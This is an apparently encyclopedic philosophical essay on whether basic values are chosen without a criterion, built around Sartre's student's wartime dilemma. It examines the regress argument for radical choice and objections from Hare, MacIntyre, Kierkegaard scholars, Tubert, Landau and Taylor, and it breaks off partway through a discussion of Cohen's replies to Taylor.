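# Are Values Chosen Without a Criterion, or Limited by an Agent's Inclinations?

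## What it means to choose a value, and what could constrain the choice

Philosophers disagree about what guides a person who takes up a new basic value, one that does not rest on any of the person's other values. Some think nothing guides the choice, while others think that what the person already wants or cares about guides it, or at least limits it. Much of the argument has centered on an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), in which he described a pupil who came to him for advice during the German occupation of France.

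The pupil's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the young man badly wanted to avenge him. His father was quarrelling with his mother and leaned towards collaborating with the Germans. His mother, grieving for her elder son and ashamed of her husband, lived alone with the pupil, her only consolation. He could go to England and join the Free French Forces, or he could stay and help her to live. He knew that his leaving, let alone his death, would leave her in despair. He also knew that whatever he did for her would certainly help her, while setting out to fight might achieve nothing, since he could be stuck indefinitely in a camp in Spain, or reach England or Algiers and spend the war filling in forms. But the war was a far larger cause than one woman's happiness. Sartre adds that the young man was also hesitating between two moralities, one of sympathy and personal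 devotion and the other of wider scope, whose validity was easier to dispute.

Sartre thought that neither doctrine nor feeling could settle the matter, and his only reply was, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent." He never says plainly in the lecture what the young man chose. He mentions him at one point as standing by his mother, but elsewhere leaves both courses open and says that neither would be irresponsible.

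The case matters beyond its period because, as Varga observes in *Existential choices*, people commonly think that they author their own lives and create an important part of who they are by choosing. That self-image needs some correcting if the young man's choice was already settled by what he loved and hated. But if nothing at all guided the choice, one may wonder what made it his.

### Values, criteria and inclinations

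A value is something an agent treats as worth pursuing or respecting, and by which it judges its options and its own desires. Judging one's desires in this way separates valuing from wanting. The student wants revenge, but he could consider that desire beneath him. (Sartre himself calls the sentiment somewhat primitive, though generous.) Sartre's own notion of value is close to this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Existentialism* (2004) explains that by "value" he means whatever a person experiences as a demand, and gives the example of an alarm clock, which the sleeper hears as a summons to get up. He gets up to go to work, and he goes to work because he is a respectable, responsible person. If he can give no further reason to be respectable, he has arrived at a basic value, one he does not hold because it serves or follows from another of his values.

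A criterion is a standard, held before the choice, by which one option counts as better than another. The student should stay if he cares most about being sure to do some good, and go if he cares most about how many people his action might serve. But he needs to know which of these standards to use, and a further standard for choosing between them would raise the same question again. When no prior standard settles a choice of basic values, the choice is criterionless, and many writers call it radical choice.

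Sartre's student already cares about both his mother and his country before he consults Sartre, so one might object, with some force, that he isn't choosing a value. But he doesn't yet have a ranking of the two, and he would be adopting one. That ranking can still be basic in the relevant sense, so long as nothing else he values implies it.

An inclination is a desire, care or disposition that the agent did not choose and already has when it makes a choice. The student's love for his mother, his anger over his brother and his longing for adventure are all inclinations. An inclination can affect a choice in two ways. It can simply push the agent towards an option, as tiredness pushes someone towards the nearer restaurant. Or the agent can treat it as a standard, and think that one course is better because he feels more strongly about it. The inclination serves as a criterion only in the second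 case.

*Choosing Values?* (Matthieu Queloz, 2020), a study of Bernard Williams's doubts about Friedrich Nietzsche, describes a difficulty peculiar to criteria for choosing values. Nietzsche hoped to choose new values by asking which ones would enhance life, but a new value changes the standard by which its holder judges how life is going. Suppose the student pictures himself as a soldier two years on. He can assess that life by the values he has today or by those the soldier would have. Queloz argues, on Williams's behalf, that the student can make the first assessment, but that it is usually irrelevant because the soldier is the one who has to live with the values. The second would be relevant, but the student can't make it, because he can imagine the soldier's verdict without being able to share it. The argument is strongest for values nobody has yet lived by, so the student's case is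 milder, since both of his moralities are familiar to him. Still, if Williams is right, a person who changes his values deeply will often have no usable standard in advance, and it would not follow that he chose freely among them. Williams himself concluded that people do not come by their values through this sort of choosing.

### Acting on a value, adopting it, coming to hold it

"Choosing a value" can mean several things, and some of the disagreement comes from confusing them. Take a young man who receives his call-up papers and refuses to serve. He has chosen an action, perhaps out of fear or because his friends are refusing too. If he then resolves to be a pacifist, and to let the avoidance of violence count in how he votes, what work he takes and which impulses he indulges, he has adopted a value. He may do all this and still feel very little about peace. He holds the value only when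 violence has come to look bad to him without his having to remind himself of the resolution.

A person can choose an action at will, and can probably adopt a value at will too, but coming to hold a value is harder. Queloz reports Williams's view that we cannot simply choose to value something, because it has to make sense to us as valuable, and we discover whether it does. The thing must engage our emotions, which depends on upbringing and habit, and it must connect intelligibly with other things we value. Isaiah Berlin, whom Queloz quotes, imagined people who worship trees and, when asked why, say only that the trees are made of wood. Berlin says he would not know what they meant, and trying harder to revere wood would not help anyone understand them.

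Choice may still play a part in coming to hold a value. In *Transformative Choices*, Ruth Chang distinguishes choices that change a person through some later event, such as an experience the choice leads to, from choices that change the person by themselves. If the conscript refused out of fear, spent the war working alongside committed pacifists, and came to share their view, his choice would be of the first kind. If his refusal itself made him a pacifist, it would be of the second kind. A defender of radical choice needs at least some cases of the second kind, because otherwise people would choose only actions and resolutions, and their values might or might not follow later.

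### Three ways inclination might constrain the choice

To say that inclinations limit which values an agent can choose is to make one of three claims, and they need different arguments.

The claim may be psychological, that is, that the agent cannot bring itself to value the thing. Queloz gives a good example from Williams. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players who cared about each other's welfare for its own sake could avoid betraying each other, so each has an excellent reason to start caring. But a player whose only reason to care is that caring would benefit him cannot make sense of the other's welfare as valuable, and he will be unable to keep up the pretence when he reflects on it.

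The claim may instead be rational, meaning that the agent has no reason to value the thing, whether or not it could. Imagine a woman with no interest in chess, nor in anything that chess might bring her. A year of living with chess players would probably make her love the game. She is therefore able to come to value it, but on this view she has no reason today to do so. The player in the dilemma has the reason but lacks the ability, so either limit can apply without the other. Queloz makes the same distinction when he says that what we inherit limits both the values we can adopt and those we can find reason to adopt.

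The claim may instead be constitutive, meaning that without prior inclinations, nothing the agent did would count as choosing. Suppose a drug removed every desire and loyalty from the student, and he then took the road to the Spanish border. He would have gone somewhere, but it is hard to say that he decided to. In *Existentialist Voluntarism as a Source of Normativity*, Andrew Jason Cohen (2008) quotes the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who writes that someone with no definite ends could not "make decisions in any conscientious way", and that whatever choices he still managed to make would be arbitrary. Cohen accepts the word "arbitrary" but defends such choices.

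The drugged student, if he does anything, is doing what philosophers call picking, which is selecting between options with no reason to prefer either. A shopper who takes one of two identical tins is picking. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser contrast this with choosing, where the act is "determined by the differences in one's preferences" (quoted in Cass Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*). Ullmann-Margalit warns against assuming that picking is always trivial, because what defines it is the balance of reasons, and reasons can balance when a great deal is at stake. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor attacks Sartre on whether someone could pick a basic value and still be making a real choice.

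The constitutive claim requires only that an agent have some inclinations, but it doesn't specify which values those inclinations permit. A defender of radical choice could accept that a creature without desires chooses nothing, and still argue that the student's many desires, taken together, leave his choice open. Showing that inclinations settle the choice takes a further argument.

### Causes and objective values

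A choice made without a criterion can still have a cause. According to *The Concept of Picking*, when a rational agent's reasons fail to single out one option, the agent falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. For example, a shopper might take the left-hand tin because it is nearer her hand, though she has no standard by which it is better. At least in principle, a choice can also follow a criterion without being causally determined. Cohen describes Robert Kane's view that an undetermined choice can still be made for reasons, because the reasons influence the agent without necessitating what it does.

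Even a complete causal history of the student's decision would not settle whether anything counted, from his own point of view, in favour of the choice he made. The dispute about values is over that question, whereas the dispute about determinism is over whether he could have chosen differently given exactly the same past.

The historical positions do mix the question of whether values are chosen without a criterion with the question of whether choices are causally determined. Sartre denies determinism in the same lecture, and Cohen builds indeterminism into his definition of radical choice. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on existentialism, existentialists start from anxiety rather than from a refutation of determinism. Anxiety here is a mood in which a person's roles and projects no longer engage him and he finds that he is not identical with any of them.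 An essay in The Philosopher even calls it wrongheaded to read Sartre as a libertarian about free will, meaning someone who thinks that free choices escape causal determination. That may go too far, since Sartre denies determinism in the lecture. In any case, someone who thinks every event has a cause can still accept that people adopt basic values without a criterion.

Whether objective values exist is also a separate question, though a more closely connected one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes realists as holding that there are facts about what we have reason to do, prior to and independent of our deliberations. A realist can tell the student that one of his options may simply be better, and that he can be wrong about which. This challenges both camps, because each assumes that anything guiding the choice must come from the agent. But a moral truth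 can serve as the student's criterion only if he has some grasp of it before he chooses, and the realist needs to explain how he gets that grasp.

Even if objective values exist, they may not settle what a person should choose. Jonathan Crowe, in *Is an Existentialist Ethics Possible?*, points out that the predicament of Sartre's student does not prove that there are no objective values. There may be several, of different types, and when they favour different actions he would still have to choose. Sartre thought that the existence of God would make no difference to his position, because a person would still have to decide whether a voice was an angel's and what a sign meant. A realist will answthat a standard can exist even if people have to interpret it. This seems right as far as it goes, since a judge interprets the law without inventing it.

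Someone who rejects realism can still hold that something guides the choice. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, denies that there are reasons independent of the will, but holds that willing anything commits an agent to certain principles. Others who reject realism hold that the agent's desires guide the choice.

### What the student does, on each view

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, would say that the student's passions move him one way or the other, and that he uses reason only to learn the facts and find the means. For Williams, the student has a reason to go to England only if he could reach that decision by sound deliberation from desires, loyalties or projects he already has. Frankfurt would expect him to find out, perhaps to his surprise, that he cares too much about one of the two to bring himself to abandon it.

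Chang would say that the options may be on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. If so, he can commit to one and thereby give himself a reason he did not have before. Agnes Callard, who writes about how people acquire values, would look at a longer stretch of his life and might find him working towards a value he only partly understands so far.

On Ariela Tubert's account in *Existential choices and practical reasoning* (2023), Sartre's student makes a nonrational choice between normative outlooks, and the outlook he chooses determines which reasons he has. The English moral philosopher R. M. Hare would have the student take everything relevant into account and then decide on a principle that he is prepared to apply to anyone in his position, with no further principle to justify the decision. For Sartre, the student invents the value by acting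 on it and cannot shift the responsibility to anyone or anything else.

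## The argument that basic values are chosen without a criterion

The main argument for radical choice is a regress. It starts from the student's difficulty in choosing between standards, where each further standard raises the same question. The steps are as follows.

1. A person who adopts a value either uses a criterion to choose it or uses none.
2. A criterion guides the choice only if the person accepts it as a good standard to choose by, and to accept it in that way is to value something.
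3. So behind any value that a person chose by a criterion there is another thing the person values, which he either chose or did not choose.
4. This series cannot go back for ever, or round in a circle.
5. It cannot stop at something the person did not choose, because a desire, an upbringing or a command bears on the choice only if he decides to give it weight.
6. So the series stops at a value that the person chose without a criterion.

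Few opponents dispute premise 4. Nobody has infinitely many standards, and if a person's values support one another in a circle, one can still ask why he lives by that circle rather than another.

Premise 2 is less secure than it looks. Hare (1952), in *The Language of Morals*, remarks that trappers know where to set their traps but often cannot explain why they chose a particular place. He thinks they are still following principles. If so, a person can follow a standard for years without asking whether it is a good one. A defender of the argument will answer that such a person has inherited his values, and that he makes the choice when he starts to question them.

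Most objections are to premise 5. Hume thinks that a passion can move a person without first being approved. Williams thinks that a person's criteria come from his motivational set (all his desires, loyalties, projects and dispositions to evaluate), much of which he never chose. Frankfurt appeals to what the person cares about, since caring can produce volitional necessity, which makes him unable to will certain things. The realist would end the series with a fact about what is worth doing, and Korsgaard would end it with principles to which willing anything already commits us. Taylor ends it with strong evaluation, his term for judging one's desires as worthy or unworthy rather than merely stronger or weaker. He also denies that the event described in step 6 would be a choice.

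Chang and Callard are harder to place. Chang could accept step 6, since she agrees that prior standards sometimes fail to settle a choice, but she thinks reason still plays a part when they do. Callard would object to premise 1, because it treats adopting a value as a single event for which the person has either a complete criterion or none.

Iddo Landau's *Foundationless Freedom and Meaninglessness of Life in Sartre's Being and Nothingness* (2012) quotes Sartre's 1943 version of the regress. We justify our choices by our values, but we chose those values too, and "nothing, absolutely nothing, justifies me in adopting this or that particular value." Sartre extends the point to reasons in general, because anyone who gives reasons has already chosen to go by them. It is hard to imagine someone who has not yet made that choice about reasons, but the argument about values doesn't depend on it.

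### Doctrine and advice

In the lecture, Sartre supports premise 5 by considering the principles the student might have used to decide. Under Christian doctrine, he should love his neighbour and take the harder road. But it is unclear which road is harder, or whether he owes more brotherly love to his mother or to the men who are fighting. Under Kant's ethics, he should treat people as ends and never as means. If he stays, he treats his mother as an end but risks treating those who fight on his behalf as means. If he goes, he treats the fighters as ends but risks treating her as a means.

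Kant forbids treating people *merely* as means, and a man who stays at home isn't obviously doing this to volunteers. But if he isn't, Kant permits both courses and the student still has no answer. A fairer complaint against Sartre is that both doctrines narrow the choice without settling it, since they rule out a good deal, such as the student denouncing his neighbours to the Germans. Sartre can reply only that the student must first accept the doctrine, but this reply relies on the regress and no longer on the vagueness of moral theories.

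He treats advice in a similar way. Some priests collaborated, some resisted and some were waiting to see who would win, so a young man who picked one of them would already know roughly what advice he would get. Hare agrees that other people cannot make our decisions of principle for us unless we first decide to listen to them, but he thinks we can have good grounds for listening. A chemistry pupil comes to trust the textbook because his own experiments usually agree with it, and a child comes to trust his elders because he was generally glad of the results when he did as they told him. So choosing an adviser needn't amount to choosing the advice. This helps the student less than the child, though, because to judge whether a priest's past advice on such matters had turned out well, he would already need to know how to weigh one person's comfort against a national cause.

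### Feeling

The student himself proposed to let his feelings decide. If he found that he loved his mother enough to give up revenge and adventure for her, he would stay, and otherwise he would go. Sartre replies that the student cannot measure this love beforehand. Someone may say that he loves a friend enough to sacrifice a sum of money for him, but he can prove it only by doing so. Similarly, the student can say that he loves his mother enough to stay with her only if he has stayed. By then he has already made the decision that he wanted the feeling to guide, so citing the feeling to justify the decision is circular. Sartre adds, following the novelist André Gide, that a real feeling and a play-acted one are almost indistinguishable, because our deeds form our feelings.

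Sartre doesn't separate two claims here. The first is that nobody can tell how strong a feeling is until he has acted on it, and the second is that the act *makes* the feeling as strong as it is. He seems to hold both, since he speaks of an action by which the affection is "defined and ratified", and later says that there is no love apart from the deeds of love.

The claim that the student can learn what he would sacrifice for his mother only by making the sacrifice is too strong. He has lived with her through his brother's death and his father's quarrels, and he knows something about what he has already given up for her. That gives him some evidence of what he would give up now, just as a man who has lent a friend money five times has a fair idea whether he would do it again. This sacrifice is larger than any the student has made before, so his evidence is weakest where he most needs it,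 but even a rough estimate gives him some guidance.

There would also be no vicious circle if the problem were only one of knowledge. A fever causes a high thermometer reading, and the reading is evidence of the fever. In the same way, love might cause the student to stay, and his staying might be evidence of the love. The circle is vicious only if staying creates the strength of feeling that he cites to justify staying, so the argument depends on the second claim.

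If the student's leaving fixed how much he loved his mother, then, oddly, he could not discover later that he had loved her more than he realised. Yet he might find in the Spanish camp that he can think about nothing but her, and draw that conclusion. Sartre could answer that his misery in the camp is a new attitude, which he is reading back into the past. This must happen sometimes, but it is hard to believe that it happens whenever people regret a decision of this kind. The weaker claim that what we do shapes what we feel is surely right, since years of nursing someone can deepen an affection. But a feeling can have a definite strength today even if it will be stronger in ten years.

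I suspect that readers of the lecture are really moved by a different argument, which Sartre could have given. Even if the student knew exactly how strong each of his feelings was, he would still have to accept that the stronger feeling should decide what he does. His proposal took that standard for granted, but he might well reject it if he thought that his desire for revenge was powerful but beneath him. This argument defends premise 5 without relying on doubtful claims about self-knowledge. A follower of Hume or Frankfurt would ask what the student is using to overrule his strongest feeling, if not something else he cares about.

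The student's case is also unusually hard. Without the war, his love for his mother would have led him to look after her, and he would hardly have wondered whether to let it. Premise 5 implies that even then he would have been choosing to give his love weight. Sartre could defend this by appealing to his view that a conscious decision to marry or to join a party probably expresses "a prior and more spontaneous decision". But this defence relies on a choice that the person need not remember making, and an opponent may reasonably call that supposed choice a disposition.

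### Whether such a choice is caprice

Sartre denies that choosing without a prior value means choosing on a whim. He equates a whim with Gide's *acte gratuit*, an act without any motive, whereas his own chooser is in a situation he must respond to one way or another. Sartre compares moral choice to painting. Nobody asks what picture an artist ought to paint, and the artist has no rules he must follow in advance, but people can judge the finished painting by its coherence.

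Sartre's comparison of moral choice to painting allows for a standard that emerges after the choice. It is less clear that painters work without one beforehand. A painter halfway through a canvas scrapes off a patch of colour because it doesn't suit what is already there. If the student's life so far is like a half-finished canvas, his past may guide him more than Sartre wants to admit.

Towards the end of the lecture, Sartre does accept a general standard. He says that a person who has seen that values depend on him can will only freedom as their foundation. He compares Maggie Tulliver, who gives up the man she loves in George Eliot's *The Mill on the Floss* because he is engaged to someone else, with Stendhal's La Sanseverina, who in Maggie's place would have taken him. Sartre regards these opposed moralities as equivalent because both women aim at freedom. The standard therefore excludes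 some choices without deciding between the rest, and it permits both of the student's options. But it is hard to reconcile with premise 5. If people choose to value freedom, someone may choose not to. If they can't help valuing it once they understand their situation, the series stops at something nobody chose.

### Hare's decision of principle

Hare came to a similar conclusion by asking what it takes to justify a decision. He imagines a clairvoyant who knows everything about the effects of his possible actions but has no principles of conduct. This man can still choose. If asked why he chose as he did, he may say that he just felt like it and might choose differently another time, in which case we could call the decision arbitrary. Or he may say that he was seeking certain effects and avoiding others. In that case, Hare thinks, the man has begun to form a principle, because choosing something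 for a certain feature means starting to treat that feature as a reason for choosing. A person can therefore act on a principle without having held it beforehand.

Hare calls this a decision of principle, and he thinks ordinary people make such decisions often. For example, an instructor tells a learner driver always to signal before stopping. When a child runs out in front of the car, the learner keeps both hands on the wheel instead of signalling. From then on he accepts the rule with an exception for emergencies, which he made himself at that moment.

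A decision about how to live differs from other decisions mainly in how far its justification has to go. We justify an action by citing its effects and the principles it follows, and we justify those principles by describing what would happen if everyone followed them. If we are pressed further, we end up describing a whole way of life. Nobody can do this completely in practice, though Hare thinks the great religions come nearest. If someone did, and the listener still asked why he should live like that, there would be nothing left to tell him, and he would have to make up his own mind. If he rejects that way of life, Hare says, "let him accept some other, and try to live by it."

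Hare denies that such a decision is arbitrary. He regards it as the best-founded kind of decision because it takes account of everything that could bear on it. Calling it arbitrary, he argues, is like calling a complete description of the universe unfounded because no further fact remains to confirm it.

This shows that the decision is informed, but not that anything supports it. Two people could study the same complete descriptions of two ways of life and make opposite decisions, and Hare would have to count both as perfectly well founded. If Sartre's student had the clairvoyant's powers, he would know whether he would get stuck in Spain and how his mother would take it, but he might be no nearer to knowing which should matter more. The analogy with the universe doesn't help much either, because a description of the universe can be false, and Hare has no equivalent of falsity for a way of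 life.

Hare takes away the clairvoyant's principles but not his desires, and even allows that the man who "just felt like" it had a reason of a sort. If he sought certain effects because he wanted them, Hume's account fits him quite well. Hare might reply that a desire is not yet a principle, since the man must still be prepared to let the same consideration count for anyone in such circumstances. This requirement does distinguish a principle from a desire by adding generality, but it doesn't show that the desire had no part in selecting the principle.

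### MacIntyre on Kierkegaard

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre did much to popularize the phrase "criterionless choice", which he used as a criticism. In *After Virtue* (1981), he argued that people in modern moral debates start from conflicting premises that they adopt for no reason. He found an early example of such a choice in *Either/Or* (1843), by the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. Half of that book consists of the papers of a young man called A, who lives for pleasure and whatever is interesting. In the other half, a judge called Wilhelm urges A to take up the ethical life, a life of duty.

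Marino's *The Place of Reason in Kierkegaard's Ethics* summarises MacIntyre's reading, on which the judge has no argument that could persuade A. The judge can say that the ethical life fulfils the demands of duty or gives a person's actions a certain meaning, but this will persuade only those who already care about duty or meaning. So A would have to choose the ethical life for no reason. But according to MacIntyre, Kierkegaard also holds that ethical principles bind us whatever our feelings and preferences. MacIntyre thinks these two views are incompatible, because a principle's authority depends on the reasons for choosing it, and one adopted for no reason is "a principle devoid of authority".

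Suppose the student decides for no reason that loyalty to his mother comes first, and a month later he is bored and miserable. If the principle binds him only because he chose it, he can choose again, and it is hard to see what he would be doing wrong.

But MacIntyre's argument depends on both halves, and Sartre gives up one of them. Sartre thinks that a person who says his values impose themselves on him is deceiving himself. When critics object that values can't be serious if we choose them, he replies that he is sorry, but without God somebody has to invent them. His position is consistent, but he has to admit that the student's principle can't bind the student if he stops choosing it. Hare is more vulnerable to the argument because he wants "ought" to carry its usual weight, but also thinks we can test what we ought to do only against standards we have accepted by our own decision.

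### The Kierkegaardians' replies

Kierkegaard's defenders mostly deny that he believed in criterionless choice. Marino points out that the judge gives A many reasons to choose the ethical life. A spends his life fleeing boredom, so his life has no unity and he can't give a coherent account of himself. The judge says that a man who cannot reveal himself cannot love, and that such a man is the unhappiest of all. A is in despair because his satisfactions depend on things outside his control, and the ethical life would be a remedy. These reasons presuppose that A wants to be happy and whole, as Kierkegaard thinks everyone does, but not that he cares about duty. Marino allows that this kind of argument could not persuade someone like Dostoevsky's underground man, who refuses to accept happiness as his final good.

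Marino also denies that anyone faces the choice between the two lives from a neutral position. A person lives the aesthetic life before he has seriously chosen anything, so someone who seriously faces the choice has already begun to leave that life.

Marilyn Piety reached a similar conclusion in a 1993 paper, which Davenport defends in *Piety, MacIntyre, and Kierkegaardian Choice* (1998). Piety argues that suffering can give a person a reason to change his view of life. Someone who lives for immediate enjoyment has to regard prolonged misery as very bad luck, while the ethical view treats suffering as an essential part of a life in time. The longer the misery lasts, the less probable it looks that it is just bad luck. The sufferer will feel the force of this reason, though, only if he takes a personal interest in how to understand his own existence. Piety calls the sufferer's judgement passionate,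 but by "passion" she means engagement with the question, which she thinks can be rational.

Bruce Ballard took MacIntyre's side against her. He found it inconsistent to offer an objective refutation of the aesthetic life and then leave the decision to passion, and he objected that nobody can specify the proper degree of passion. Davenport replies that Ballard overlooks the possibility that reasons can support the ethical life without forcing anyone to choose it. This seems right to me. A patient can have excellent reasons to stop drinking and still keep drinking, and nobody would infer from this that if he does stop, he will have no reason for stopping.

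Davenport's own reply addresses the point about authority. When someone who knows the traffic laws drives for the first time, the laws begin to apply to her conduct, and in time she becomes a reckless driver or a careful one. Her decision to drive didn't give the laws their authority. Similarly, he argues, A's choice makes the difference between good and evil matter in A's own life but doesn't create that difference. Davenport borrows from Frankfurt the idea that a person takes sides among her desires, unlike a creature that merely acts on them, and on this reading A chooses to start taking sides.

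This answers MacIntyre only if morality already gets its authority from somewhere else, as traffic laws get theirs from a legislature. Davenport concedes that his earlier work left a gap here, and he suggests filling it with Piety's idea that people have an inherent desire to make sense of their experience.

Several of these writers returned to the dispute in *Kierkegaard After MacIntyre* (2001), a collection of fourteen essays that Davenport edited with Anthony Rudd. Five of the essays discuss the reading of *Either/Or* in *After Virtue*. According to a review by Wietzke, Peter Mehl argues in the opening essay that for Kierkegaard human beings must respond to moral and spiritual needs that arise naturally in their experience. MacIntyre contributed a response in which, according to Balcı (2016), he restated his criticism more strongly than before.

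Kierkegaard's defenders seem to have the stronger argument about him, at least based on the reasons the judge gives. But their defense doesn't help Sartre or Hare, because it rejects premise 5. They argue that the series stops at despair, or at a longing to be whole, and nobody chooses to have those. If they are right, Kierkegaard, whom MacIntyre treated as an early exponent of criterionless choice, thought that something in the chooser guides the choice.

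### Choosing between normative outlooks

Tubert accepts that reasons don't settle such choices, but her explanation doesn't depend on Sartre's views about feeling. Each of us has a normative outlook, her term for the motives and ways of seeing the world that determine which reasons a person has. Most choices take place within an outlook. A woman whose outlook gives great weight to security has a strong reason to take the steadier of two jobs, and she would be irrational to ignore it. An existential choice is a choice between outlooks. Since a person's reasons depend on her outlook, she has no independent reasons for ranking one outlook above another.

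Tubert therefore calls the choice nonrational rather than irrational, because an irrational person goes against the reasons she has, and someone making an existential choice has run out of reasons that could settle it. Tubert contrasts this view with accounts that try to show that existential choices are rational. She also concludes that every choice, even the sensible decision about the job, rests on an outlook that reason did not determine, and that existential choices only make this visible.

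An obvious objection is that anyone facing such a choice already has an outlook, which should help them choose a new one. The student has one when he walks into Sartre's office, and sometimes an existing outlook does settle the choice. But his includes commitments to both his mother and his country, and these conflict, so it may not rank the alternatives. He may also be wondering whether to keep his present outlook at all, and it would be strange to use that same outlook to decide.

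Still, this defends less than Sartre claimed. A person whose outlook was not determined by reason did not necessarily choose it. His parents, his temperament and the war may have given it to him. Frankfurt could agree that our reasons rest on something we did not select by reasoning, and add that most of us did not choose it either. So both sides can accept that every choice has a nonrational background. Only the claim that people sometimes choose between outlooks favours radical choice, and to support it Tubert needs cases in which a person's existing motives leave the matter open.

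### Whether foundationless choice makes life absurd

Sartre argues in *Being and Nothingness* that a choice that rests on nothing is absurd, and so is the life a person builds on it. He thinks that only a being that chose without restriction and yet had a foundation for its choices could escape this absurdity, and that such a being is impossible. He infers that human consciousness is by nature unhappy.

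Landau grants Sartre's whole theory of choice but rejects the inference from "nothing justifies my values" to "my life is absurd". He argues that Sartre needs a further value to draw it, that values are acceptable only if something independent of our choice justifies them. But if we are free to choose all our values, we should be free to reject this one too. A person could be what Landau calls a "proud subjectivist", who knows that his basic values have no further support and is content to treat them as axioms.

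Sartre might reply that he was using "absurd" as a description. In a passage Landau quotes, he says the choice is absurd because it is "beyond all reasons", which only repeats that it has no criterion. In that sense the conclusion follows, and it gives no reason to be upset. But Sartre also says that people are condemned to despair, which does require the extra value. Landau considers whether Sartre could treat the demand for justification as part of the fixed structure of human existence, but sees no reason why that demand should be fixed when every other value is open to choice. If Sartre insisted that it was fixed, he would be conceding that we do not choose all our standards.

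Landau's view faces a difficulty as well. Somebody who badly wants his values to have a foundation may resolve to stop wanting one and find that he still does, just as the conscript could resolve to be a pacifist and still feel little about peace. Whether a person can become a proud subjectivist may depend on his temperament. Landau names Frankfurt among the philosophers who are comfortable without objective justification for their values, but Frankfurt is an awkward example for a defender of radical choice, because he doesn't think people can simply choose what to care about.

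## Whether a choice with nothing behind it is a choice

The regress argument ends at a value that somebody chose without a criterion. Taylor doubts that anyone could choose a value that way, and he thinks Sartre's own example of the student shows why. He argued this in "Responsibility for Self" (1976), which he revised in 1985 as "What Is Human Agency?".

1. If the claims of the student's mother and of his country existed only because he had chosen them, he could end his dilemma whenever he liked by cancelling one of them.
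2. He can't do that.
3. So he did not create the claims by choosing them.

Middelkoop's *A Phenomenological Defence of Radical Re-evaluation* (2020) quotes the central passage, where Taylor says the young man could otherwise escape by "declaring one of the rival claims as dead and inoperative." Cohen quotes the next step, where Taylor says the young man could also have a grievous dilemma about whether to get an ice cream cone, and then decide not to have it.

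The second premise is easy to believe. If the student had announced the next morning that his mother no longer mattered, his friends would have thought he was lying or ill. Sartre might answer that the student could cancel her claim, but only by becoming a very different man. In *Being and Nothingness*, Sartre describes a hiker who gives in to tiredness, and who could have kept walking only by changing his whole way of relating to the world. But the student would mind becoming a different man only because of other things he values. If he had chosen those values too, he could cancel them as well, and then he would have no reason to mind the change.

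One might instead doubt the first premise, since people often create claims they can't cancel. A woman who promises to drive a friend to the airport can't release herself by changing her mind. But people already had reason to keep their promises before she made hers, and her friend is now relying on it. Taylor's premise concerns claims that exist *only* because of the student's choice, and nothing would keep such a claim in force once he chose differently.

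The argument is good, but it shows less than some readers suppose. Its three steps don't establish Middelkoop's conclusion that the moral worth of the options is not up to the student and that the student is responding to values in the world. A follower of Hume could say that the student can't cancel his mother's claim simply because he can't stop loving her at will. The argument also doesn't address how the student ranks the two claims. Sartre could accept that the student did not invent either claim and insist that he invents their order, though Sartre would then have to give up the general thesis that values exist only through our choices.

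### Strong evaluation and plumping

Taylor's further objection does concern the ranking, and it depends on his idea of strong evaluation. He started from Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their own desires. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates what Taylor added with someone eating ice cream on a beach. If she hesitates between vanilla and strawberry, she only has to find out which she feels like. Taylor calls a person who decides this way a simple weigher. If she sees a child drowning, she regards the desire to save the child as worthier than the desire to finish her ice cream, without comparing how strong the two desires are. She would think less of herself if she didn't want to save the child.

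The two sorts of evaluation also differ in what happens when the desire goes away. Someone who wanted vanilla yesterday and wants strawberry today has lost nothing and has no reason left to choose vanilla. But if she stopped caring about drowning people, she could hardly dismiss the change by saying that she didn't feel like helping today.

In *Sources of the Self* (1989), Taylor went further and said that the standards of strong evaluation do not get their validity from our desires, inclinations or choices. People could make judgements of worth even if this claim about the source of the standards were false. Frankfurt would accept that people judge their desires but deny that they need standards independent of what they care about. Taylor's objection to Sartre requires only that the chooser did not create the standard by making the choice it guides.

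Suppose the student goes to England. If he went because he wanted to more, he registered a preference, as one does with ice cream, and his choice was not radical. If he went because he judged fighting to be worthier, he relied on a strong evaluation that the choice did not create. For the choice to be radical, he must have done neither, in which case, Taylor says, he "simply throws himself one way". According to Taylor, readers fail to notice this because Sartre's theory goes on "surreptitiously assuming strong evaluation". Before the student chooses anything, we already think that a grieving mother and an occupied country matter. If he had asked Sartre which of two identical boarding houses to live in, nobody would have thought that the same answer, that he was free, revealed anything about values.

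But Taylor's description leaves out that a student who can't rank the two claims still has reasons for each. Kane thinks this is enough for the student to act for a reason whichever option he chooses. Cohen disagrees, even though he defends radical choice. He argues that if the reason for going was no more compelling than the reason for staying, it did not bring about the decision, and the choice was based on nothing even though there were reasons for each option.

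Kane and Cohen may be answering different questions. If someone met the student in London in 1943 and asked why he was in uniform, he could truthfully say that he came to fight the Germans, and that answer would be complete. If asked why he came *instead of* staying with his mother, he might have nothing to say. He therefore differs from the drugged man on the Spanish border, who had no purpose in going there. Taylor is right that nothing supports the student's ranking, but "throws himself" poorly describes a man who leaves home to fight.

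Taylor also does not think that a strong evaluator always has a criterion ready. He says that if I ask whether it is honest to smuggle a radio through customs, I have a definite yardstick, because I know what honesty is. But if I ask whether my deepest evaluations are right, I have only "my deepest unstructured sense of what is important", which I try to put into words. On this account, the student might ask himself whether leaving would be courage or running away from a miserable house, and find that one description fits better than he would like.

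This brings Taylor closer to Sartre than his tone suggests, since both deny that the student can look up the answer. They disagree about whether the student discovers anything in choosing. But if the student's sense of what matters really has no structure, two incompatible descriptions might express it equally well, and Taylor doesn't explain what would decide between them. Middelkoop also finds Taylor's arguments too thin here and tries to strengthen them with Heidegger's view that people grasp their world as significant before they reflect on it.

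### Cohen's replies to Taylor

Cohen thinks Taylor begs the question. Taylor assumes that a self with convictions already exists before the choice and evaluates the options. For Sartre, a person is what he wills, so nothing of him exists before the choice except an ability to will. If Sartre is right, Taylor can't object that the radical chooser secretly relies on his strong evaluations, because the chooser has none yet.

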